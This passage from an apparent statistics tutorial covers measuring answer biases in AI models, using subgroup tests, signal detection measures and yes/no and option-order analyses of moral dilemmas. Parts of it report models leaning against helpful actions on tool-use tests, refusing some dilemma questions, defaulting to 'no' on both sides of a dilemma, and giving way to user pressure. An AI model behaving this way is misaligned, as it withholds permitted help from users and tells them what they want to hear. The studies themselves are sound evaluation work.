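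Testers also need to choose what to compare each cell with. Comparing every pair of sixteen cells would take 120 tests, and correcting for that many would hide all but the largest gaps. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with all the others combined. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares each group with items that differ from it in every attribute that defines the group, so it would compare young women with older men.

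If the attributes were adjective and truth value, the toolbox's method would miss the stacked-attention model's leaning towards "small", because it would compare "big, true" sentences with "small, false" ones. Both kinds are about big objects, and the model gets about 26% of each right. Comparing "big, true" sentences with all the others would reveal the gap, 26% against 57%. The simplest solution is to add the object's actual size to the attributes.

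A correction for 16 tests is too weak if the tester looked at many possible groupings and tested only the most striking one. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing groups after seeing the results. *SubROC* (2025) deals with this by searching for suspicious groups in one part of the data and testing them on another. Testers who draw their pictures with a program can also generate new pictures and check whether the same gap appears.

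### Testing the difference directly

Some testers check each class separately and report a bias if only one result is significant. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, explain the mistake with an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug. Deaths were 27% lower with the drug among 500 older patients and 29% lower among 260 younger ones. Only the result for the older patients was significant, because there were more of them. A test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.89, so there was no evidence that the drug's effect depended on age.

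*p value variability and subgroup testing* describes an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If the data are split into two equal halves, each half has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Even if the effect is the same in both halves, there is a 50% chance that exactly one will give a significant result.

An interaction test examines the difference itself. For adjective and truth value, the interaction is the gap between true and false sentences with "small", minus the same gap for sentences with "big". With the estimated cells of the stacked-attention model, this is

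(72 − 26) − (26 − 72) = 92 points

with a 95% margin of about 8 points. A model with no leaning would be near zero. So would a model that leans towards the answer "true" equally under both adjectives. If it answered "true" 80% of the time whatever the sentence, its accuracy would be 80% on true sentences and 20% on false ones for both adjectives, and the two gaps would cancel. The interaction therefore picks out a leaning in the judgement about size.

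When a test has more factors, researchers often use logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome from all the factors together. They fit the regression with and without the interaction and check whether the interaction improves the fit by more than chance would. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does this in a study of models that give way to pressure from the user. The effect of the type of pressure depended on how the conversation was divided into turns (p = 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹), so the researchers compared types of pressure separately for each setting.

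Interaction tests need a lot of data. An interaction between four cells has twice the margin of error of a single cell, so with 500 items per sentence type and an accuracy of 50%, the interaction's margin is about 9 points. Godolphin and colleagues note that researchers sometimes accept a p-value below 0.10 for this reason, but say they should agree on that threshold in advance.

### Repeated training runs

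All these tests concern one trained model. They help to judge whether its gap would persist on new items, but another training run of the same design might not produce the gap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Overall accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on one kind of item, such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

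Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar problem in speech recognition. They trained a system six times, changing only the random seed, which affected things like the order of the training examples. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between runs, while the usual 95% interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. On new recordings similar to the training data, the six runs differed by 0.04 points, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

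A larger test set does not solve this. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for their measure of inequality became nine times narrower, but the variation between runs hardly changed. Training on more varied data reduced the variation for most groups without removing it. Their estimates come from six runs of one type of model, and they say their figures for how many runs a study needs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

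In MALeViC, FiLM's accuracy on SET+POS-hard had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across three runs. Sampling error for a single run is about 1.1 points, so most of that variation must come from training. The best run, at 73%, therefore overstates FiLM's typical accuracy, which averaged 65.1%.

The stacked-attention model's accuracy varied much less across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but runs with similar accuracies can favour different labels. A run that called 73% of objects "big" could also score 49%. Pezzelle and Fernández give the breakdown only for the best run, so their result shows that one trained model favoured "small". They would need the breakdown for every run to show that the design tends to produce models that do so.

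### Items that are not independent

The margins above also assume that the items are independent. Questions about the same picture or passage often succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take this into account:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

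SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *sᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average of the *sᵢ*. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

The correction can raise or lower the standard error, as pairs of sentences that differ only in the adjective show. Suppose a test contains 1,000 such pairs. A model that judges each object's size consistently will get both sentences in a pair right or both wrong. The 2,000 items then have the sampling error of 1,000 independent ones, and the margin at 50% accuracy rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points. A model that always answers "true" gets one sentence in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% on any set of such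 pairs and the clustered standard error is zero.

Even this correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals were still wrong for small tests, and they recommend Bayesian methods that model the clusters explicitly. A regression can do something similar by giving each item its own baseline. *Talked Out of the Truth* did this because it used every item under five kinds of pressure. Differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variation that the other factors did not explain.

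### Usual and unusual labels

A model can also lean towards an answer only when the item has a feature that usually went with that answer in training. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) presents a test for this. In SNLI, one of the datasets used in the paper, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the training examples containing "nobody", 2,368 had the label "contradiction" and only 13 had another label. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears, even though the word alone should not determine the answer.

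Serrano and colleagues divide the test items containing such a word into two sets. The usual-label set has the items whose correct answer is the label most strongly associated with the word in training, and the unusual-label set has the rest. A model that has not learned the association should be about equally accurate on both.

The diagnostic uses a permutation test to check whether a higher accuracy on the usual-label set could be due to chance. The test keeps the size of both sets and the total number of correct answers fixed, and considers every way of distributing the correct answers among the items. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the usual-label set has at least as many correct answers as it actually got. Suppose that six of ten items have the usual label, and the model gets exactly those six right. There are 210 ways to distribute six correct answers among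 ten items, and only one puts them all in the usual-label set, so the p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005.

Serrano and colleagues pooled the items containing any of the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, to avoid a separate test for each word. An item that contains several of these words can belong to both sets. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large three times on each of three datasets. For SNLI and a set of possibly duplicate questions, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. For the third dataset, QNLI, the p-values were 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, so the result was significant at the 5% level in two of the three training runs.

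A big test set can produce a very small p-value even when the gap between the two accuracies is small, so testers should report both accuracies alongside the p-value.

In a test like MALeViC, an object's area could take the place of the word, since large areas usually go with "big". A model that used a fixed cut-off would do better on the usual-label items than on the others, and the test would detect it. A model that called everything small would probably go undetected. It would be right about the small objects and wrong about the big ones in both sets, so its two accuracies would be equal if both sets had the same share of small objects. Detecting that model requires comparing its accuracy on small objects with its accuracy on big ones.

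Unusual-label items may also be harder for other reasons. Serrano and colleagues suggest that some of theirs may be of lower quality because of how the dataset was made. In MALeViC, they would be harder because they are close to the threshold. With k = 0.29, an object of area 110 in SET+POS-hard counts as small only if all the objects of its shape have areas from 90 to 120, and its area is then below the threshold by at most about a fifth of the range. A model that had learned the right rule but measured areas imprecisely would make more mistakes on such objects, so the tester would again need to compare items at the same distance from the threshold.

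## Separating a leaning towards one answer from an inability to tell

A model that calls most big objects small may be unable to tell the two apart, or it may tell them apart well but require too much evidence before it answers "big". The first model needs better training, while changing the decision threshold could fix the second. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the two faults.

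### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that an observer reduces what it has noticed about an item to one number, the evidence, and answers "yes" when that number reaches a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child scoring 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the threshold. For a language model, the evidence could be the log-probability of the word "true" minus that of "false", with the threshold at zero.

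Signals are items for which "yes" is correct, and all other items are noise. A "yes" to a signal is a hit, and a "yes" to noise is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of signals that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of noise items that do. Some signals give weak evidence and some noise items give strong evidence, so the two distributions of evidence overlap. Lowering the threshold for a "yes" therefore raises both rates. An observer can get more hits and fewer false alarms only if the overlap shrinks.

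Two formulas turn the rates into a measure of ability and a measure of leaning:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a given share of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the answers do not separate signals from noise. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the observer leans towards "yes" and positive when the observer leans towards "no".

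In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the evidence averages 0 for noise and 2 for signals, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The observer says "yes" to 93.3% of the signals and 30.9% of the noise. The z-values of these rates are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, so remedies that assume inspectors have become less able to see faults would fail.

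### The size model

With "small" as the signal, the stacked-attention model has a hit rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.74:

d′ = 0.583 − 0.643 = −0.06

c = −½(0.583 + 0.643) = −0.61

With 1,000 objects of each size, the 95% margins are about 0.12 for d′ and 0.06 for c, if the items are independent. The model's discriminability is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and its leaning towards "small" is clear. An invented model with the same criterion but a d′ of 2 shows the difference:

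| | Stacked attention | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | −0.06 | 2 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Small objects correct | 72% | 95% |
| Big objects correct | 26% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 49% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy with c = 0 | 49% | 84% |

Moving the threshold to the midpoint raises the invented model's accuracy by another 4 points. Moving it would not help the stacked-attention model, which would lose about as much accuracy on small objects as it gained on big ones.

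The value of c depends on the choice of signal. With "big" as the signal, d′ stays the same and c becomes +0.61. With "true" as the signal, c is 0 and does not show the leaning.

### Rates of 0 or 1

If an observer says "yes" to every signal or to none, z is infinite and the formulas break down. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of items in each class. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, used simulations to compare it with a common alternative, which changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1 and moves them inwards by 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and on average it always underestimated d′. The alternative could err in either direction, and for an observer with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate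 of 95%, its average estimate from 100 trials was only 0.56.

Voxtral, an audio model, judged all 96 pairs of speakers to be familiar with each other. Its corrected rate of "familiar" answers is therefore 48.5/49, or 99%, in both classes, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.32. With ten times as many pairs and the same behaviour, c would be −3.08, so the value of c mostly reflects the size of the test. The d′ of 0 is also weak evidence that the model can't tell the classes apart, because if all the evidence lies on one side of the threshold, the answers will be identical however well the evidence separates the two classes.

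### Moving the threshold

If answer probabilities are available, a tester can check whether this is what happened by computing the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other, so the AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) explains the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

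For the test of "big" and "small", the tester records the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" for every sentence, and reverses the sign for sentences with "big", so a high number always means evidence for "small". Without the reversal, the threshold would apply to the answer "true", and moving it could not correct a leaning towards "small". The tester then computes the AUC for small objects against big ones, picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy on one part of the data, and applies it to the rest. If the deficit disappears there, the fault was in the threshold.

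Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran such a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time and scored exactly 50%. But the difference between its log-probabilities for "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The average difference was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold for answering "YES", so even the invalid conclusions got that answer.

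The items came from 30 logical structures. Villuri and colleagues fitted one threshold on 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, which is about as high as the ranking allows. If the two distributions are normal with equal spreads, the AUC is the share of a standard normal curve below d′/√2, and the best possible accuracy on a balanced test is the share below d′/2. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80%. The original threshold accounted for 31 points of the lost accuracy, and the remaining errors came from overlap between the two distributions.

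The same model also answered "YES" to every question in a second test, which asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For routes of four to six moves, the AUC was only 0.54. The model's answers were equally uninformative in both tests, but changing the threshold would barely help here.

A threshold fitted to one prompt may not suit another. When Villuri and colleagues applied a fitted threshold to a different wording of the question, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two wordings had similar offsets and 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. Testers should refit the threshold for each wording.

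A model that gives varied answers can also make poor decisions despite a high AUC. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on menus of candidate answers to arithmetic problems. The AUC was 0.985, yet Jev handled only 88 of 200 menus without a mistake. On 55 menus it accepted more than one candidate.

### Rankings below chance

Lowering the threshold produces more "yes" answers, but it doesn't change which of two items has more evidence. A leaning that affects all items equally therefore can't push the AUC below 0.5. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies this argument to models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Such a bias towards "human" cannot make the evidence for "AI" stronger in the human texts than in the AI ones. If the AUC is below 0.5 by more than sampling error, the evidence must be in reverse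 order. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34 on German chat messages.

Villuri and colleagues found an even clearer reversal when they had models answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03. Fitting a new threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but swapping the two letters would have made the ranking almost perfect. The model could distinguish conclusions that followed from those that did not, but it had the two letters reversed.

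A strong leaning towards one answer can cause low accuracy on the other class, as in the stacked-attention model, so low accuracy on one class does not show that the evidence is inverted. Even a clearly negative d′ can be misleading, because the formula assumes that the evidence is equally spread in both classes. Suppose the evidence for noise averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for signals averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2. An observer with a threshold of −2 says "yes" to 93% of the signals and 98% of the noise, which gives a d′ of −0.5. The AUC is 0.67, so the evidence still tends to be higher for signals than for noise.

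As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, yes-or-no answers can't show whether the spreads are equal. Checking that requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings or probabilities. The stacked-attention model's answer probabilities would therefore measure its ability more reliably than the single pair of rates does.

Pooling can also create a false inversion. If one prompt draws more "yes" answers than another but has fewer items for which "yes" is right, the combined AUC may fall below 0.5 even though the model ranks the items correctly under each prompt. Computing the AUC separately for each prompt avoids this.

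### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is by rescaling the model's scores before the choice, so it might work like a threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 8,000 factual questions and seven temperatures. Cacioli counted a correct answer as a signal and a wrong one as noise, and used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence. If temperature only moved the threshold, c would change and the AUC would not.

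The AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures, far more than the 0.016 that Cacioli had set in advance as the limit for "no change". In nearly every case, the criterion moved steadily towards less leaning. Cacioli's explanation is that a different temperature can produce a different answer, so the model is no longer assessing the same items.

Accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, while the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved further apart, so the higher AUC did not mean that the models knew more. Log-probabilities also reflect how fluent an answer is, which means the AUC measures more than knowledge of the facts. Judging by the slope of the ROC curve on z-scales, the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. This makes the simple formula for d′ unsafe for such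 data.

Temperature can't serve as a threshold for one-word answers, because raising it pulls the rate of each answer towards 50%, whichever answer the model favours. If the score for "true" is 3 higher than the score for "false", the model answers "true" 95% of the time at temperature 1 and 82% of the time at temperature 2. To move the threshold, a tester has to add a constant to the difference between the two scores.

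### A test with a fixed zero

The value of c depends on the mix of items in a test, so a c of 0 can mean different things on different tests. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT to measure criteria on a common scale. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a particular tool would be wise. A rule calculates how strongly the facts favour the tool.

The situation is a whole number *v*, with 0 as the goal. A very dry room is −2 and a dangerously wet one is +3. The tool changes the number by some amount *e*, and the evidence for using it is how much closer to the goal it brings the room:

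ΔU = |v| − |v + e|

The correct answer is "yes" if ΔU is above zero. Two tools and two states make a group of four questions:

| | Very dry room (−2) | Dangerously wet room (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (+2) | ΔU = 2, yes | ΔU = −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | ΔU = −3, no | ΔU = 3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the room needs. For each tool, only the state changes, and the correct answer changes with it. The main set has 1,880 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". Language models estimated the direction and strength of each tool's effect, and the rule used these estimates to determine the correct answers. Some estimates will be wrong, but when Dong and colleagues altered them until a quarter of the answers changed, the ranking of the models barely changed.

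For each model, they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope *a* measures how strongly the answers depend on the evidence, and is analogous to d′. The crossing point τ is the amount of evidence at which the curve reaches 50%. It is analogous to the criterion, though it is closer to c divided by d′. A model with a positive τ answers "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

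Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The criterion was well determined for 21 of the models that they ran without step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of these leaned against acting. The median model said "yes" to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. In four of the 16 models that also answered reversed questions, the leaning was mostly a preference for the word "No". Larger models within a family usually had a steeper slope, but size did not determine the criterion. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

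The slope also correlated with d′ at about 0.7 on three of four other tests of when to act. But the criterion's correlation with c was near zero on two of the four, weak on a third, and dependent on three models on the last. A tester therefore can't assume that a model cautious on one test will be cautious on another.

When2Call, one of these other tests, includes cases where the right response is to call a tool and cases where it is not. It shows what a single accuracy figure can leave out. The balanced accuracies and criteria below are from Dong and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated from those values using the formulas for d′ and c.

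| | gemma-2-9b | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| c | +0.76 | −0.64 |
| Calls the tool when it should | about 40% | about 86% |
| Calls the tool when it should not | about 10% | about 58% |
| d′ | about 1.0 | about 0.9 |

The first model should call tools more often and the second less often. But a better threshold would raise their accuracies to only about 70% and 67%, because neither model separates the two kinds of request well.

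Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion by shifting a model's internal activations towards "yes" and training an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the result. In Qwen3-8B this moved τ from +2.33 to −2.11 without significantly changing the slope, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 60% to 64%. Training the same model on correct answers more than doubled the slope and raised accuracy to 78%. Most of Qwen3-8B's errors on FLIPACT therefore came from poor discriminability, even though its leaning was strong.

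The leaning mattered more on QuestBench, where the model must say whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. In 92% of 288 flip pairs, each with one complete and one incomplete problem, the original Qwen3-8B's evidence for "yes" was stronger for the complete problem. Yet the model answered "No" to both problems in 187 pairs. After the shift, it got both right in 117 of those 187, while ranking the pairs about as well as before. The single-point d′ rose by 0.72 although the AUC hardly changed, which is the kind of error that unequal spreads cause.

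### When the threshold is part of the meaning

Even a boundary fixed at zero can be disputed. Some actions in FLIPACT overshoot and leave the state as far from its goal as before. Their ΔU is 0, so the rule rejects them, but the models accepted them almost as often as helpful actions. Dong and colleagues say they cannot tell from their questions whether the models' boundary or the rule's is wrong.

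The word "big" makes it hard to separate a leaning from an inability to tell, because its meaning includes a threshold. A model that puts the threshold in the wrong place has the wrong concept, whereas someone who hears a faint tone but is reluctant to report it still knows what a tone is. Suppose a model measures rectangles perfectly and compares each one with the others, but counts only the top 10% of the range as big, when the answer key counts the top 29%. With rectangles of 40, 60, 90 and 110, its threshold is 103, so it calls the 90 small. Its AUC would be close to 1 and a new threshold would fix nearly all its errors, so signal detection analysis would show only a leaning towards "small".

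A wrong reference set is harder to repair. If the model compares the rectangle with every shape in the picture, its threshold is off by an amount that depends on the other shapes, so no single correction works for all pictures and the AUC also falls.

A model's answers about the largest objects help to distinguish a strict definition of "big" from a reluctance to say the word. However strict the definition, the biggest of several rectangles of clearly different sizes is a big rectangle, so a model that often calls it small must have some other fault. Similarly, in FLIPACT the median share of "yes" answers was only 46% even where the evidence for acting was strongest, which a different boundary between wise and unwise actions could not explain.

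With a language model, the tester can also state the threshold in the prompt. If the errors disappear, the model was able to apply the rule and had been using a different convention.

The stacked-attention model labelled about 27% of the objects in the SET+POS-hard sentences big, and did so no more often for big objects than for small ones. A strict definition of "big" does not explain this, because SET+POS-hard leaves out the biggest object of each shape. A model that labelled only the top 10% of the range big would therefore label every object in the sentences small.

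## Separating the verdict from the answer word and its position

A criterion measures how strongly a model favours "yes", but not why. A model that answers "yes" is usually endorsing a proposition, choosing the word "yes" and choosing the option listed first in the prompt, all at once. A bias towards any one of these will make it answer "yes" too often, which on a true-or-false test looks like a bias towards "true". Testers can tell these biases apart by reversing the question, swapping the order of the options and replacing the answer words.

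### "No" to both sides of a dilemma

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the language models they tested leaned towards "no" on moral questions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, names the models tested as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Three studies compared the models with people. The first had 285 participants and used 22 dilemmas. The second, with 474, reworded dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The third, with 491, used everyday problems adapted from Reddit.

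404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question is either whether you leave the meeting to help or whether you stay in it rather than help. Anyone with a settled view should answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

| | Do you leave to help? | Do you stay? |
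|---|---|---|
| Prefers to help | yes | no |
| Prefers not to act | no | yes |
| Prefers the answer "no" | no | no |

A tester who asked only the first question could not distinguish the last two rows. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models, which endorsed inaction more often than people did (omission bias). Most of the models also favoured "no" however the question was worded, which people did not. 404 Media reports that the average yes-no difference on the Reddit problems was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. In a fourth study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without chat training had neither.

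This shows that the models were inconsistent, but not whether the verdict, the word or its position drew them to "no".

### Stance and bias

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, tried to separate the verdict from the answer word and its position. The test has 20 dilemmas, 19 of which use Cheung and colleagues' text. In each, an action with good overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. The prompt asks either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" that action and is otherwise the same.

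Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, as in the "approve" question. Let p₋ be the share that favour it when "no" does, as in the "oppose" question. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The bias, b, is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". It equals twice the yes-rate over the two questions, minus 1. A model that always answers "no" has a b of −1 and a z of 0.

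In an invented example, a model answers the two questions many times, with the options printed in either order:

| Question | Options as printed | Answers "yes" | Favours the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | 30% | p₊ = 0.30 |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | 10% | p₋ = 0.90 |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | 50% | p₊ = 0.50 |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | 30% | p₋ = 0.70 |

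With "yes" printed first, z is 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.20 and b is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60. The model slightly favours the action, but someone who asked only whether it approved would conclude the opposite.

With "no" printed first, z is still 0.20, but b is only −0.20. The two values of b separate the pull of the word from the pull of the position:

word = (−0.60 + −0.20) / 2 = −0.40

position = (−0.60 − −0.20) / 2 = −0.20

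The negative position value means the model favours the option printed last. The two parts add up to −0.60, the bias in the usual order. Huang calls this the apparent bias.

### Neutral labels

The word part still combines the word "no" with the act of rejecting. To separate them, Huang had models answer with a letter. In one version "A" stands for yes and "B" for no, and in the other the meanings are swapped. Combining the two assignments with the two verbs and the two printed orders gives eight prompts per dilemma.

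Across the eight prompts, each letter means "yes" equally often and each meaning comes first equally often, so a preference for a letter or a position cancels out of the overall share of affirmative answers. The model's moral views cancel out too, because half of the questions ask about approval and half about opposition. If the share differs from 50%, the model tends to affirm or reject regardless of the question, which Huang calls verdict attachment. Verdict attachment is on the same scale as b.

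Letters need the same balancing as words. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral judgements. They concluded that some earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much step-by-step reasoning the model may do. The full set of results has 1.35 million trials. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Two of the models, both with reasoning switched off, had very different biases:

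| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" or "no" | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, "A" or "B" | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Pull of the letter, "A" or "B" | −0.40 | −0.12 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions when "yes" came first. When "no" came first, it answered "yes" to about 26%. But when it answered with letters, it strongly preferred one of the letters and had no clear tendency to reject.

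Neutrality does not seem to explain why Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions. A model that is neutral about an action neither approves of it nor opposes it, so it should also reject both propositions when it answers with letters, and Sonnet 4.5 did not. The evidence is incomplete because many of its replies were unusable. Only 11 dilemmas had a full set of replies with letters, and in the yes-or-no version more replies were unusable when "no" came first.

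GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a simple audit with reversed questions, because its apparent bias is close to zero (95% interval −0.18 to +0.02). But when the answer labels were letters, it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time. Combined with its average stance, this implies that it affirmed about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. In a consistent model, the two figures would add up to 100%. With "yes" and "no" as labels, they were about 40% and 57%, which add up to 97%. The pull toward the affirmative answer was almost as strong when the labels were "1" and "2" (+0.38) or plus and minus signs (+0.39), so it is not specific to letters.

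Huang also found that Luna preferred "I do" by 0.29 when the labels were "I do" and "I do not" and their meanings were swapped half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that a pull towards the word "no" cancelled the pull towards affirming in the yes-or-no version. Having to translate a verdict into a label, an extra step, may itself have changed how the model answered.

The result also depends on how the question is reversed. In another experiment, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, as in the roommate example, instead of changing only the verb. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. This audit would therefore have flagged Luna, which the first audit passed, and for leaning the other way. Repeating identical prompts on different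 dates changed Luna's average stance by only 0.001, so a change in the model over time is unlikely to explain the difference. Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no" with both kinds of reversal.

An auditor should therefore try more than one way of reversing the question and use the labels that the model will have in practice. A verdict attachment of +0.42 describes Luna's behaviour with one set of prompts and is weak evidence of a general habit of agreeing. The choice of models also matters. Huang had concluded from an earlier, smaller group that no frontier model had any appreciable verdict attachment.

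### The effect of reasoning

Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering reduced its apparent bias from −0.91 to −0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position bias, reducing it from −0.13 to −0.02, but had no clear effect on the answer-word bias. This is further evidence that the two biases are distinct.

As Luna's reasoning setting rose from none to low to high, its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, while its apparent bias hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). An auditor who looked only at "yes" and "no" would have seen almost no effect of reasoning.

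However, a reasoning setting doesn't guarantee how much a model will reason. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. Testers who compare settings should report how much reasoning the model actually did.

### Why easy dilemmas hide the bias

A model with a firm view will give the same verdict however the question is put, so the bias appears mainly on dilemmas where the model is undecided. Huang describes this with a curve:

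p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the verdict changes with the stance. Suppose m is −0.2 and s is 0.2. On a dilemma where θ is 0, p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b is −0.46. Where θ is 0.8, p₊ is 0.95 and p₋ is 0.99, so b is only −0.04, and the model would pass a test made up of clear-cut cases like this one.

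Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning both showed almost no apparent bias. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull from the answer word would have shown up. It did have a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters. Gemini 3 Flash, however, was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fitted curves suggest that its firm views mostly conceal a considerable pull towards the word "no" and a smaller one towards the first option.

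Huang also used the curves fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas. The predicted biases were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, and the measured biases were −0.49 and −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. Reusing the old average would have predicted the position bias better, so there is still little evidence that the curves are useful for forecasting.

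Repeating a question is no substitute for changing its form, because differences between repeated answers accounted for only about 10% of the variation in ratings between forms in the typical configuration. The number of dilemmas also limits precision. In Huang's simulations with 18 dilemmas, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average, so results near zero deserve little weight.

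### Three ways to recover the stance

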